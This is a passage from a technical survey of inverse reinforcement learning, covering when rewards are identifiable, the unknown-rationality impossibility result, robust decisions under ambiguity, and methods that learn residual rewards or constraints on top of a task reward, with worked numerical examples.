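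which has rank 3, so the pair passes the test. If both discount factors were 0.9, the rank would be 2.

We can also see directly what the second agent adds. With $v(A)=0$ and $v(B)=c$, its log-odds of moving from A are

$$1.39-(0.9-\gamma_2)\,c.$$

At $\gamma_2=0.5$, an agent with the plain reward ($c=0$) still moves from A 80% of the time. With the deposit reward ($c=10$), it moves only 7% of the time, because a refund of 10 on the next step is now worth only 5, less than the deposit of 9. The second agent's log-odds therefore determine $c$.

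Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise answer. If the observer's estimate of the second agent's log-odds is off by 0.025, the error in $c$ is about 0.06 when $\gamma_2=0.5$ but 2.5 when $\gamma_2=0.89$, because the observer divides by the difference between the discount factors. The observer must also know both discount factors. If the second agent has the deposit reward and a true discount factor of 0.6, but the observer assumes 0.5, the estimate of $c$ is 7.5 instead of 10. When the transitions are estimated, the test result itself can be wrong, because small errors can change the rank, as Rolland and colleagues note. Noise alone could make two copies of the same environment appear to pass.

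A deadline can replace a second discount factor. If an agent has nothing to gain after its last step, it considers only immediate rewards on that step. In A it would then move 80% of the time under the plain reward and 0.05% under the deposit reward. Cao and colleagues show that observing a single agent with a known deadline can be enough to tell rewards apart if the agent's reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the environment offers sufficiently varied paths. In the two-state example, a horizon of two steps is enough.

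Some ambiguity remains however many agents are observed. Rolland and colleagues prove that the reward is never identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of the agent's actions, like the weather or a stock market that the agent is too small to affect. A bonus for sunny days never affects behaviour, for the same reason as the rain feature in the section on linear rewards. Detecting it would require an environment in which the agent controls the weather.

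### Unknown rationality

These results all assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It describes an agent by a pair $(p,R)$, where $R is the agent's reward and the planner $p$ is a function that maps rewards to policies. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy $p(R)$.

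Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner ignores its input and always returns the observed policy. Take the agent that always moves from A and stays in B. Its behaviour fits all of these descriptions:

- It has a reward of zero and acts out of habit.
- It gets a reward of 1 for exactly the actions it takes, and picks whichever action pays most immediately.
- It gets a reward of −1 for exactly those actions, and picks whichever action pays least immediately.

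Observing an agent in more environments can rule out some descriptions of it, as swapping the two roads did at the junction in the first section. But a competent agent with reward $R$ and a perfectly incompetent agent with reward $-R$ behave identically in every environment. If $-p$ is the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ would do with $-R$, then $(-p)(-R)=p(R)$ for every planner $p$ and reward $R$.

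The usual way to choose between explanations that fit equally well is to prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the planner $p$ and reward $R$, and argue that this doesn't help. Any pair that fits yields the policy after one short extra instruction, "apply $p$ to $R$", so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The descriptions in the list need little more than the policy, so they are among the simplest that fit. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic description of a person is longer because it also has to specify which actions were mistakes. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward adds almost nothing to the length of a description.

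They acknowledge that this part of the argument is only semi-formal. Program length depends on the programming language, and a contrived language could make the realistic description the shortest. Their conclusion applies to "reasonable" languages, a term that nobody has defined satisfactorily.

When two explanations of an agent's preferences make identical predictions, the difference between them still matters if someone intends to act on those preferences. A person who wants to help the agent has to know whether to bring it to B or keep it away. By contrast, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post about the paper, accepts that scientific theories are interchangeable if they agree on all possible data, since we can use either one to make predictions.

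A more promising reply is that observers can use more than behaviour. We could assume that the agent does better by its own standards than it would by acting at random. This rules out the agent that picks the worst action and the one that acts out of habit with a reward of zero, but not the one that likes its own actions. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention work that learns the planner from data, either by assuming that the agent is close to noisily rational or by training on examples. For instance, if we know that people want money, we can learn how they plan from their choices between cash prizes. Armstrong and Mindermann maintain that these methods still need an assumption that we can't get from behaviour alone. They call such assumptions normative and point out that people must already share some of them, since they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

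Another suggestion is that apparent biases are the best use of limited mental resources in the environments where people evolved. This would give the observer an independent reason to expect some planners over others. Armstrong and Mindermann object that working this out seems extremely difficult, and that it would require human goals to match what evolution selected for, but the two differ.

The impossibility result shows that the observer must assume something about the planner, but not that the assumption must be as strong as soft optimality. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) includes a weaker assumption, that the agent's return is within some margin $t$ of the best possible. At $t=0$ the agent is a strict maximiser. A larger $t$ allows for more mistakes, but it also leaves more rewards consistent with the behaviour.

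### When the remaining rewards disagree

Ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining rewards give the same answer to the question we are asking. Skalse and colleagues state this as a condition. Let $f(R)$ be the data that an agent with reward $R$ would produce, and let $g(R)$ be the answer we want. The data are sufficient if, for any two rewards,

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\quad\text{implies}\quad g(R_1)=g(R_2).$$

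For the two-state agent, $f$ is the observed policy. The plain and deposit rewards give the same $f$, so any question that has different answers under the two rewards fails the condition.

| Question | Plain reward | Deposit reward |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the agent move from A? | 80% | 80% |
| What would a strict maximiser do here? | Go to B and stay | Go to B and stay |
| How often would it move from A if $\gamma$ were 0.5? | 80% | 7% |
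| How often would it press "move" in A if the button were broken? | 80% | 0.05% |
| How much more is it worth to start in B than in A? | 0 | 10 |

The first two answers are safe in this environment, even though the observer knows very little about the reward. Rolland and colleagues give a similar result for transfer. Under a rank condition on three environments, any reward that fits the experts in two of them leads to an optimal policy in the third, even if the reward is not identifiable. Ambiguity about a bonus for sunny days is also harmless, unless the observer wants to know whether the agent likes the sun.

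Skalse and colleagues also prove that if the $Q$-function does not determine the answer to a question, neither does anything computed from it, including the policy. The $Q$-function depends only on the average reward of each action, so even an observer who knew it exactly could not learn the reward for an impossible transition.

### Decisions that allow for the ambiguity

Lazzati and Metelli criticise this condition because it is hard to check outside simple cases and gives only a yes or no. If two remaining rewards lead to slightly different decisions, the data fail the test even if the difference has almost no effect on performance.

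They propose to measure the cost. Let the feasible set $\mathcal{F}$ contain every reward that fits the data, and let $L(r,x)$ be the loss from making decision $x$ when the true reward is $r$. Most existing methods pick one reward from $\mathcal{F}$ and act as if it were correct. Lazzati and Metelli instead choose the decision with the smallest worst-case loss,

$$\min_x\max_{r\in\mathcal{F}}L(r,x).$$

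They call this number the uninformativeness of the data for that decision. It is zero if one decision is best under every reward in the set.

Suppose we have to press buttons on behalf of the two-state agent, which is in A with the "move" button broken. We know from its past behaviour that $c$ lies between 0 and 10. "Move" is better by 1.39 under the plain reward, and "stay" is better by 7.61 under the deposit reward. A method that recovered the plain reward would always press "move" and could lose 7.61 per press. Always pressing "stay" loses at most 1.39. The robust decision is to press "move" 15% of the time, which loses at most 1.17 on average. If observing a second agent then narrowed $c$ to between 9.8 and 10.2, "stay" would be right under every remaining reward, and the uninformativeness would fall to zero.

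When the decision is which reward to report, the robust choice can lie outside the feasible set, just as the centre of a ring lies outside the ring. Lazzati and Metelli find this counterintuitive because existing methods all look for a reward that fits the data.

Worst-case guarantees depend heavily on the bounds placed on the reward. In the example, $c$ was at most 10. If $c$ could be any positive number, pressing "move" even occasionally could reduce the total reward by an unlimited amount. Lazzati and Metelli avoid this by restricting all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. They give an efficient algorithm for only one family of problems, assessing how much better one policy is than another, and test it in a proof-of-concept experiment.

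The same calculation shows how much the feasible set depends on the assumption about rationality. If the planner could be anything, the set contains every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which implies that for any policy, there is a reward under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss. With two options whose rewards lie between −1 and 1, the largest possible loss is 2, and the best an observer can do is toss a coin, with an average loss of up to 1.

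## Splitting the reward into a task part and a residual part

An observer who already knows part of an agent's reward has less to infer. The known part is often the task reward, because a designer wrote it down or trained a policy on it. Several methods therefore learn only the residual reward.

### What sets a residual reward apart

A residual reward normally changes what the agent does, unlike potential shaping, which designers add to a task reward to speed up training. An inferred residual can still contain shaping, because behaviour in a single environment gives no evidence of whether shaping is present.

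Residual policies differ from residual rewards because they correct actions directly. For example, an engineer might keep an existing steering controller and train a second one that adds two degrees of steering to the right. That correction suits only this controller on this road, whereas a reward for driving in the right lane still makes sense when the car or the road changes.

Task reward can outweigh a residual reward, but not a constraint. For example, a driver who loses 5 units of reward for crossing a solid line will usually cross it to gain 6 units for progress. If the driver treats the line as a constraint instead, no amount of progress will make them cross it.

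Part of any estimated residual is error. If an observer infers the overtaking car's preference for the right lane from 100 decisions, the estimate is $0.5\pm0.2$, or $0.5\pm0.29$ if the observer also estimates the prior policy from 100 of that policy's decisions. More data reduces this error, but it doesn't correct a wrong task reward. Suppose the observer assumes that a driver values progress at 1 per unit, but the driver values it at 0.5 and has no lane preference. The log-odds of overtaking are then 0.1 instead of 0.2, and an observer whose only residual feature is the lane will conclude that the right lane is worth 0.1 to this driver.

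### One private reward across many tasks

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) considers a person who has the same private concerns, such as health, money and the law, whether fetching coffee, driving to work or talking to colleagues. In each task, the person maximises $\theta_\star+R$, where $R$ is a known task reward and $\theta_\star$ is an unknown private reward. Both assign a number to each state, and the values of $\theta_\star$ lie between −1 and 1. For a self-driving car, $R$ might reward successful parallel parking, while $\theta_\star$ rewards the courtesy of not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

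The learner faces a sequence of tasks, and each one follows the same protocol:

1. The learner receives an environment and a task reward, which may both be new.
2. It proposes a policy.
3. The person compares this policy with the best one under $\theta_\star+R$. If the loss is at most $\epsilon$, the task ends there.
4. Otherwise the learner has made a mistake, and the person demonstrates an optimal policy.

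The learner keeps an ellipsoid of candidate values for $\theta_\star$ and acts optimally for $c+R$, where $c$ is the ellipsoid's centre. After a mistake, it knows that the person's policy is better than its own by more than $\epsilon$ under $\theta_\star+R$. Under $c+R$, its own policy was at least as good. Subtracting one comparison from the other cancels the task reward and leaves

$$(\theta_\star-c)^\top(\mu_{\text{person}}-\mu_{\text{learner}})>\epsilon,$$

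where each $\mu$ holds the discounted share of time that a policy spends in each state. This inequality rules out half of the ellipsoid. The learner encloses the other half in the smallest ellipsoid that contains it, and moves on to the next task.

Each mistake shrinks the ellipsoid's volume, and the volume cannot fall below a certain size because the learner never discards candidates very close to $\theta_\star$. The number of mistakes is therefore at most

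$$2d(d+1)\log\frac{4\sqrt d}{\epsilon},$$

however perversely someone chooses the tasks. Here $d$ is the number of states minus one. With 11 states and $\epsilon=0.1$, the bound is about 1,065 mistakes. For linear rewards, a bound of the same form holds with $d$ as the number of features, so a large state space does no harm. Amin and colleagues also construct tasks on which every algorithm makes a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\epsilon)$, so some growth with $d$ is unavoidable.

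If a person can demonstrate only single trajectories instead of a whole policy, the learner pools its mistakes in batches to average out the noise, and the bound grows by a factor of roughly $1/\epsilon^2$. The person starts each demonstration from the state where the learner went wrong, since a fresh run might never reach that state.

A learner can make few mistakes without knowing $\theta_\star$. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration forever and learn nothing more. A learner that chooses its own tasks can learn much more about $\theta_\star$. Amin and colleagues give it an environment in which each state offers a choice between staying forever and moving to a reference state with a total reward of 0. Suppose the private reward of one state is 0.3. The person stays when the task reward is 0, leaves when it is −0.5, and stays when it is −0.25, so the private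 reward lies between 0.25 and 0.5. Ten such tasks narrow the range from a width of 2 to about 0.002. Each demonstration shows the person's choice in every state, so the ranges for all states narrow at once.

Two private rewards lead to the same optimal policies in every task if and only if they differ by the same amount in every state, so optimal behavior across all possible tasks determines the private reward up to an additive constant. To see why, suppose $\theta$ and $\theta'$ differ in some other way, and set the task reward to $-\theta'$. A person with private reward $\theta'$ then gets zero everywhere and finds every policy optimal. A person with private reward $\theta$ gets more in some states than in others, so some policies are worse than others in a suitable environment. Amin and Singh's earlier analysis, which had no task reward, also left the scale of the reward undetermined.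 Here the task reward fixes the scale, because a private reward of 0.3 offsets a task reward of −0.3 but not one of −0.6.

These results require that the person maximises total reward exactly, adds the task reward unaltered to their private reward, and has a private reward that never changes. Someone who is less courteous when late for work violates the last assumption, unless the state includes the time.

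### When the stated reward is in doubt

A designer who writes a task reward may get it wrong. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the stated reward as evidence about the true one. They assume that the designer had a particular training environment in mind and tended to choose a reward that works well there. If $\tilde\theta$ are the stated weights and $\tilde\pi$ is the policy they produce in that environment, then

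$$P(\tilde\theta\mid\theta^*)\propto\exp\big(\beta\,\theta^{*\top}\mu(\tilde\pi)\big).$$

This is the softmax model of choice again, except that the designer chooses among rewards instead of actions. Here $\beta$ measures how reliably the designer picks a good reward. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the stated reward makes a robot avoid grass. Before seeing the stated reward, the observer thought avoiding grass was equally likely to be better or worse by 2 in true reward. At $\beta=1$, seeing it raises the probability that avoiding grass is better from 50% to 88%.

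The stated weights give no information about situations missing from the training environment. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example of a robot whose designer tested it on maps without lava. Every weight on lava leads to the same behaviour on those maps, so the robot learns nothing about lava from the stated weight. If it takes a stated weight of 0 literally, it will cross lava to save a step. In their grid-world simulations, the robot avoided lava far more often when it planned for the worst plausible weight. The same caution would also keep it away from harmless terrain that the designer never tested.

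In this formulation, the residual is the correction $\theta^*-\tilde\theta$, and the observer infers a distribution over corrections. The observer needs no demonstrations but has to know which environment the designer had in mind.

### Penalties and limits

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning also starts from a known reward, but it explains the agent's departures from that reward by an unknown constraint. The agent solves

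$$\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\Big]\le\delta,$$

and the observer infers the cost function $c$. The reward has to be known because many combinations of rewards and constraints explain the same demonstrations. As *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains, these methods generally look for the smallest set of constraints that accounts for the data.

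An early method, from *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), chooses the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable. Suppose the known reward implies a 40% chance that an operator would send a courier robot through a hospital ward, but none of the operator's ten demonstrations enters the ward. Forbidding the ward rules out that 40%, so each demonstration becomes $1/0.6\approx1.67$ times as probable, and all ten together become about 165 times as probable.

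The usual way to solve a constrained problem is to subtract a multiple $\kappa$ of the cost $c$ from the reward $r$, and raise $\kappa$ until the agent obeys the limit. The agent then maximises $r-\kappa c$, which looks like a task reward plus a residual. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that it is tempting to ignore the constraint and recover this modified reward with ordinary IRL.

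Earlier methods for inferring constraints solve three nested problems. They search for a cost, adjust its multiplier, and train a policy for each multiplier. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) shows that the multiplier is redundant if the class of costs contains every positive multiple of each of its members, because doubling the cost has the same effect as doubling the multiplier. If rewards and costs are also weighted sums of the same features, the problem is ordinary IRL with a known term added.

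They tested this on five simulated robots whose constraints were mostly limits on horizontal position, using a small neural network for the cost. They measured the reward collected before the first violation and the share of episodes with a violation. Averaged over the five tasks, their full method earned more reward than an established three-level method and did better on nearly every summary of the violation rate. The largest improvement came from penalizing any cost assigned to the expert's trajectories, which should be zero if the expert is safe.

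The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropping the multiplier, because the two implementations used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Results also varied widely across the five runs of each task. Hugessen and colleagues therefore don't claim that ordinary IRL is always better.

Treating a constraint as a penalty becomes risky when the environment changes. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an agent that avoids a state on its shortest path. In the hospital, suppose the detour around the ward gives 1 unit less reward than the route through it, and the operator always takes the detour. Either a ban on the ward or a penalty of 1.5 for entering it would explain this. In a second hospital, where the detour gives 3 units less reward, a robot that maximises reward with the penalty will go through the ward.

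Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that changes in the reward or in the transitions can cancel a learned penalty in this way. This makes an additive correction less safe to transfer than a constraint. However, their upper bound on the number of samples needed is smaller for an additive correction than for a constraint, by a factor of about $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.9$.

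Hugessen and colleagues maintain that their method transfers as well as the older ones. The two claims are compatible because they concern different uses of the learned correction. Yue and colleagues carry it over as a fixed amount of reward, so it stays at 1.5 in the second hospital. Hugessen and colleagues would carry it over as a constraint and find a new multiplier, which would rise above 2 and keep the robot out. That works if the learned function is positive where the expert refused to go and zero elsewhere. But a residual reward can be negative in some places and positive in others, and it can contain shaping, so converting it into a constraint requires further assumptions.

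### Learning the residual without the task reward

The methods so far require someone to write down the task reward. Chen and colleagues need only a policy already trained for the task. In MEReQ, a person watches the robot and takes over when its behaviour departs from what they want. The person's reward is the unknown task reward $r$ plus a weighted sum of residual features,

$$r_{\text{expert}}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\theta^\top\phi_{\text{res}}(s,a).$$

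Let $\xi_k$ be the $k$-th stretch of control by the person, and write $r(\xi)$ and $\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi)$ for totals along a stretch. Using the 2008 trajectory model with $\lambda=1$, the log-likelihood is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_k\big[r(\xi_k)+\theta^\top\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi_k)-\log Z_k(\theta)\big],$$

$$Z_k(\theta)=\sum_\xi p(\xi)\,e^{r(\xi)+\theta^\top\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi)},$$

up to a constant, where $p(\xi)$ comes from the environment and the sum covers stretches as long as $\xi_k$. The term $r(\xi_k)$ doesn't depend on $\theta$, so its derivative is zero. Differentiating $\log Z_k$ brings down a factor of $\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi)$ and leaves an average under the model, so

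$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=\sum_k\Big(\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi_k)-\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim P_\theta}\big[\phi_{\text{res}}(\xi)\big]\Big).$$

Only the residual features appear in the gradient, which otherwise has the same form as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL. But the task reward still affects the second term, because $P_\theta$ depends on the full reward. To estimate that term, the algorithm needs a policy for $r+\theta^\top\phi_{\text{res}}$, even though $r$ is unknown.

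Residual Q-learning, which Li and colleagues had introduced in an earlier paper, supplies such a policy. Let $Q$ and $V$ be the soft-optimal values for the task reward, and let $\hat Q$ be the values for the full reward. Define the residual value as $Q_{\text{res}}=\hat Q-Q$. Subtracting the soft value equation for $Q$ from the one for $\hat Q$ cancels $r$:

$$Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)=r_{\text{res}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\lambda\log\sum_{a'}e^{(Q_{\text{res}}(s',a')+Q(s',a'))/\lambda}-V(s')\Big].$$

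The prior policy $\pi$ satisfies $Q(s',a')-V(s')=\lambda\log\pi(a'\mid s')$. Moving $V(s')$ inside the logarithm therefore gives

$$Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)=r_{\text{res}}(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\lambda\log\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s')\,e^{Q_{\text{res}}(s',a')/\lambda}\Big].$$

Everything on the right is now available. Repeating this update yields $Q_{\text{res}}$, and the new policy is

$$\hat\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_{\text{res}}(s,a)/\lambda}.$$

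The method thus reweights the prior policy's probabilities. Under the prior policy, the car overtakes with probability 0.55, and the residual reward for staying in the right lane is 0.5. The new probability of overtaking is $0.55/(0.55+0.45\,e^{0.5})\approx0.43$, the same as in the first section. Chen and colleagues also allow the old and new policies to have different temperatures.

The algorithm first runs the current policy under a person's supervision and records where the person takes over. It then adjusts the weights and the policy in a simulator until the gradient is small. It repeats these steps with the improved policy until the person controls the robot for less than a chosen share of the time.

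### Why the prior policy can stand in for the task reward

$\lambda\log\pi$ equals the task reward up to potential shaping, by the formula in the previous section for rewards that share a policy. Adding the same residual to both gives two full rewards that also differ only by shaping, so they have the same soft-optimal policy. This shaping depends on the transitions and discount factor under which the prior policy was trained, so $\lambda\log\pi$ can replace the task reward only while both stay the same.

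The two-state agent from the previous section shows how using the logarithm of a policy as the task reward can fail. Suppose the agent's true task reward is the deposit reward, but an observer uses the logarithm of its policy, which is the plain reward. Suppose also that a residual of 1 for pressing "move" in A is added to each. In the original environment, both totals make the agent press "move" in A about 85% of the time. If the button breaks, the observer's total predicts 92%, while the true total gives 0.13%. The residual is correct in both environments, but the observer's substitute for the task reward is wrong in the new one.

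The argument also requires the prior policy to be soft-optimal at a known temperature. Chen and colleagues trained their bottle-pushing policies with soft actor-critic, an algorithm that maximises reward plus entropy. For the highway, they used a deep Q-network. A standard deep Q-network learns the values of a policy that always takes the highest-value action, so the assumption may hold only approximately there.

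### Tests on a highway and with a bottle

In the highway simulator, the prior policy's reward was −0.5 for a collision and up to 0.4 for speed. The expert's reward also included up to 0.5 for being in the right-most of three lanes. In the second task, a six-jointed arm pushed a wine bottle to a goal. The prior policy would push at any height, while the expert preferred to push near the bottom so the bottle wouldn't tip over. In both simulations, the expert was a trained policy that took over according to fixed rules.

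The table shows how many steps of expert control each method needed before the expert intervened less than 5%, 10% or 15% of the time. The figures are means over eight random seeds with 95% confidence intervals. Both comparison methods infer the full reward by maximum entropy, one starting from the prior policy and the other from a random policy.

| Task and intervention rate | MEReQ | Full reward, from prior policy | Full reward, from random policy |
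|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, 5% | 2,252 ± 408 | 4,330 ± 1,255 | 4,363 ± 1,266 |
| Highway, 10% | 1,201 ± 476 | 1,612 ± 673 | 2,871 ± 1,357 |
| Highway, 15% | 933 ± 97 | 1,336 ± 468 | 2,005 ± 840 |
| Bottle, 5% | 2,342 ± 424 | 2,976 ± 933 | 5,298 ± 2,000 |
| Bottle, 10% | 2,213 ± 445 | 2,636 ± 468 | 4,536 ± 1,330 |
| Bottle, 15% | 2,002 ± 387 | 2,618 ± 436 | 4,419 ± 1,306 |

MEReQ needed the fewest expert steps in every row, but its interval overlaps that of the full-reward method that also starts from the prior policy in every case except the highway task at 5%. For the bottle task, Chen and colleagues also measured the average return under the expert's reward, using policies that had reached the 10% threshold. The expert scored −115.9, MEReQ −140.5, and the same full-reward method −214.1. HG-DAgger, an imitation method that learns no reward, came second to MEReQ with −157.5.

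They also ran three trials per method with a human in control, stopping at 5%. The human was told to keep the car in the right lane, or to make a real robot arm push the bottle near its base. On the highway, MEReQ took 654 steps of human control, compared to 1,270 for full-reward IRL from the prior policy. With the bottle, it took 423, compared to 564. With only three trials per method, these results are only suggestive, especially the one for the bottle.

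Some of the reduction may come from MEReQ being given, in advance, a list of the features on which the person and the prior policy may differ. The true residual used a single feature in each task, while the full-reward methods had three or four weights to learn. Chen and colleagues evaluate interventions, returns and the distribution of features, but they don't compare the learned weight for the right lane with the true value of 0.5. The tests therefore mainly show that the method produces good policies.

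Interventions are also an unusual sample of behaviour, because a person tends to take over when something is already going wrong. The algorithm estimates the model's side of the gradient from whole simulated runs, rescaled to the length of the person's interventions, so the two sides may start from different situations. To partly compensate, the algorithm treats the early part of each uninterrupted stretch as behaviour that the person approved of. In the bottle task, this cut the expert steps needed to reach the 5% threshold from 3,338 to 2,342. On the highway, it made training steadier but barely changed the number of steps. The adjustment assumes that a person who doesn't intervene is satisfied, but they may be distracted.

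### A neural residual on an imperfect prior reward

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, replace the weighted sum with a neural network and learn from comparisons. Their reward is

$$\hat r(s,a)=r_0(s,a)+g_\psi\big(s,a,r_0(s,a)\big),$$

where $r_0$ is a prior reward that stays fixed and $g_\psi$ is the residual. The network receives the prior reward's value as an extra input, so its correction can depend on what the prior reward already gives. An ensemble of three networks computes the residual, each with three layers of 256 units, and a final squashing function keeps the output between −1 and 1. This limit plays the part of a penalty on large corrections.

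A person or a program picks the better of two short segments of behaviour. The model predicts these choices with the rule that Brown and colleagues used for ranked demonstrations. Training adjusts only $g_\psi$, while a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the robot on the current sum.

The researchers tried three kinds of prior reward: a hand-written formula, a reward function that the language model GPT-5 wrote from the environment's source code, and a reward learned by IRL from 50 demonstrations. One such formula was the negative sum of the distances from the robot's hand to an object and from the object to its goal. The tasks from Meta-World, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, were pressing a button, sweeping a puck into a hole, opening a door and unlocking one. A program that knew the true reward answered 50 comparisons every 5,000 steps. With ten seeds per task, all three versions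 learned faster than PEBBLE, which learns the whole reward from comparisons.

Keeping the prior reward fixed seems to matter. When Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues used comparisons to further train the reward learned from demonstrations, success on the button task levelled off at 20%. When they kept that reward fixed and added a learned residual, success reached 100%. The retrained network's gradient fell to nearly zero as soon as the training objective changed, so the network stopped learning.

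The prior reward also helped when some of the answers were wrong. The table gives the success rate on the button task after the program flipped a random 10% or 15% of its answers. The baseline is another method that learns the whole reward from comparisons.

| Prior reward | 10% wrong answers | 15% wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 16.0% | 2.3% |
| Hand-written | 98.8% | 46.0% |
| Written by GPT-5 | 91.3% | 48.7% |
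| Learned from demonstrations | 46.5% | 28.8% |

On a real robot arm, the size of the advantage depended on the task. After 600,000 training steps in simulation, policies trained with a residual picked up a cube and carried it to a goal in 85% of trials, while PEBBLE's never succeeded. For pushing the cube, the success rates after 800,000 steps were 95% with a residual and 90% for PEBBLE. Five volunteers answered 400 comparisons on a simulated window-opening task, and the residual model again learned faster. But the interface showed them each segment's total reward as a reference, so their answers were not fully independent of that reward.

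### What the residual does when the prior reward is poor

A prior reward can be incomplete or wrong. On the button and door-unlocking tasks, training on the prior reward alone gave a success rate of 60% at best. Adding the residual raised it to 100%, even with a prior that only rewarded moving the hand towards the object. Even a prior reward of random numbers did not prevent learning.

The researchers also reversed the sign of the hand-written reward, so that it favoured moving away from the object and the goal. The robot still learned to press the button every time. Because the network takes the prior reward's value as an input, it can learn that lower values go with preferred behaviour. If the prior reward is $-x$ where it should be $x$, a residual of $1.5x$ gives a total of $0.5x$, which ranks behaviour correctly. The limit of 1 on the residual doesn't prevent this correction as long as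 the prior reward is small enough. On the door-unlocking task, the reversed prior made learning slower than with PEBBLE, which uses no prior reward.

GPT-5's reward for a simulated two-legged walker has a subtler fault. It correctly rewards forward speed, an upright torso and the right height, but it adds them together, while the true reward multiplies posture by speed. As a result, a walker that stands still at the right height gets half the maximum reward. The residual must first cancel this incentive to stand still, and learning was slower than with a prior that rewarded only an upright torso.

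The walker also shows that a linear residual can be too limited. If $u$ is posture and $v$ is speed, and the prior reward is $u+v$ but the true reward is $uv$, the residual has to be $uv-u-v$, which no weighted sum of $u$ and $v$ can equal. A designer who saw the problem could add the product as a feature. A neural network suits the work of Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues because they don't know in advance how the prior reward will be wrong, their robot sees only camera images and its own position in some tasks, and they have thousands of comparisons to train on, including 5,000 for the button task.

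Chen and colleagues address a narrower problem, in which the prior policy already performs the task well, the person's preference concerns a quantity that someone can name, and each step of human control takes effort. A linear model with one weight for the right lane can learn the direction and strength of the preference from a few hundred steps. A neural network would also have to learn from those steps that lane position matters and speed doesn't, and it could assign reward to anything that happened to coincide with the person's interventions.

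The choice also affects how easily a reader can interpret the residual. MEReQ's residual for the highway can only use the features on its list, so a positive weight on the right lane has a clear meaning. A neural network's residual can include anything the prior reward lacks. With the sign-reversed prior, it includes the entire task reward plus a correction for the prior's mistake, so it would be wrong to read it as the robot's extra preferences when it mostly rewards pressing the button.

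## When the task part and the residual part can be identified

An observer can interpret a residual reward as a preference only if the agent's behaviour rules out very different residuals. This depends on what the observer knows about the task reward and which functions the residual is allowed to be.

### A known task reward and an unrestricted residual

Suppose the observer knows the task reward exactly and allows the residual to be any function of state and action. Subtracting a known function from the full reward removes none of the ambiguity in it. If one residual fits the agent's behaviour, so does that residual plus

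$$h(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[h(s')]$$

for any function $h$ of the state. This is the shaping ambiguity described earlier, with one free number per state.

Take the two-state agent again, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$, and let its task reward be the plain reward. Under that reward alone, it moves from A 80% of the time and stays in B 80% of the time. If the observer sees exactly this behaviour, both of these residuals fit it:

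| Residual | Stay in A | Move from A | Stay in B | Move from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Deposit | 0 | −9 | 1 | 10 |

A large inferred residual is not, on its own, evidence that the agent has a further aim. Here the agent does exactly what its task reward predicts, but someone who saw only the deposit residual would conclude that it hates entering B and badly wants to leave.

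One way to detect such a residual is to add up its rewards along different courses of action. As before, the discounted gains after entering B cancel the loss of 9 on entry. The total from A is therefore 0 whatever the agent does, so the residual gives the agent no reason to prefer one course over another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves the general result that all rewards that fit the same soft-optimal behaviour assign the same difference in value to any two policies, as long as the transitions and the discount factor stay the same. An easier check is to delete the residual and see whether the predicted behaviour changes.

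When the agent does depart from its task, one residual that always fits is

$$r_{\text{res}}(s,a)=\lambda\log\frac{\hat\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)},$$

where $\hat\pi$ is the observed policy and $\pi$ the soft-optimal policy for the task reward. If the agent moves from A 90% of the time instead of 80%, this residual is 0.12 for moving from A and −0.69 for staying there. It is zero whenever the agent behaves as the task reward predicts, so it raises no false alarm of the deposit kind. It is still only one member of the family, and another member may be the agent's real residual.

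Knowing the task reward doesn't reveal the temperature either. Suppose the observer assumes $\lambda=2$ for the two-state agent. The inferred full reward is then twice the plain reward, up to shaping, and the residual is a second copy of the task reward. The observer would think that the agent cares about its task twice as much as it does. Restricting the residual to a few features can prevent this, because the known task reward then sets the scale of the full reward.

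### Two learned parts

The problem is worse when the observer has to learn the task reward too. Write the full reward as $w^\top f+g$, where $f$ holds the task features, $w$ their weights, and $g$ is the residual. For any vector $\delta$,

$$w^\top f+g=(w+\delta)^\top f+\big(g-\delta^\top f\big).$$

If $g$ can be any function, the weights $w$ are arbitrary. For example, a driver may value progress at 1 per unit and the right lane at 0.5. A weight of −3 on progress gives the same total reward if the residual is 4 per unit of progress plus 0.5 for the right lane.

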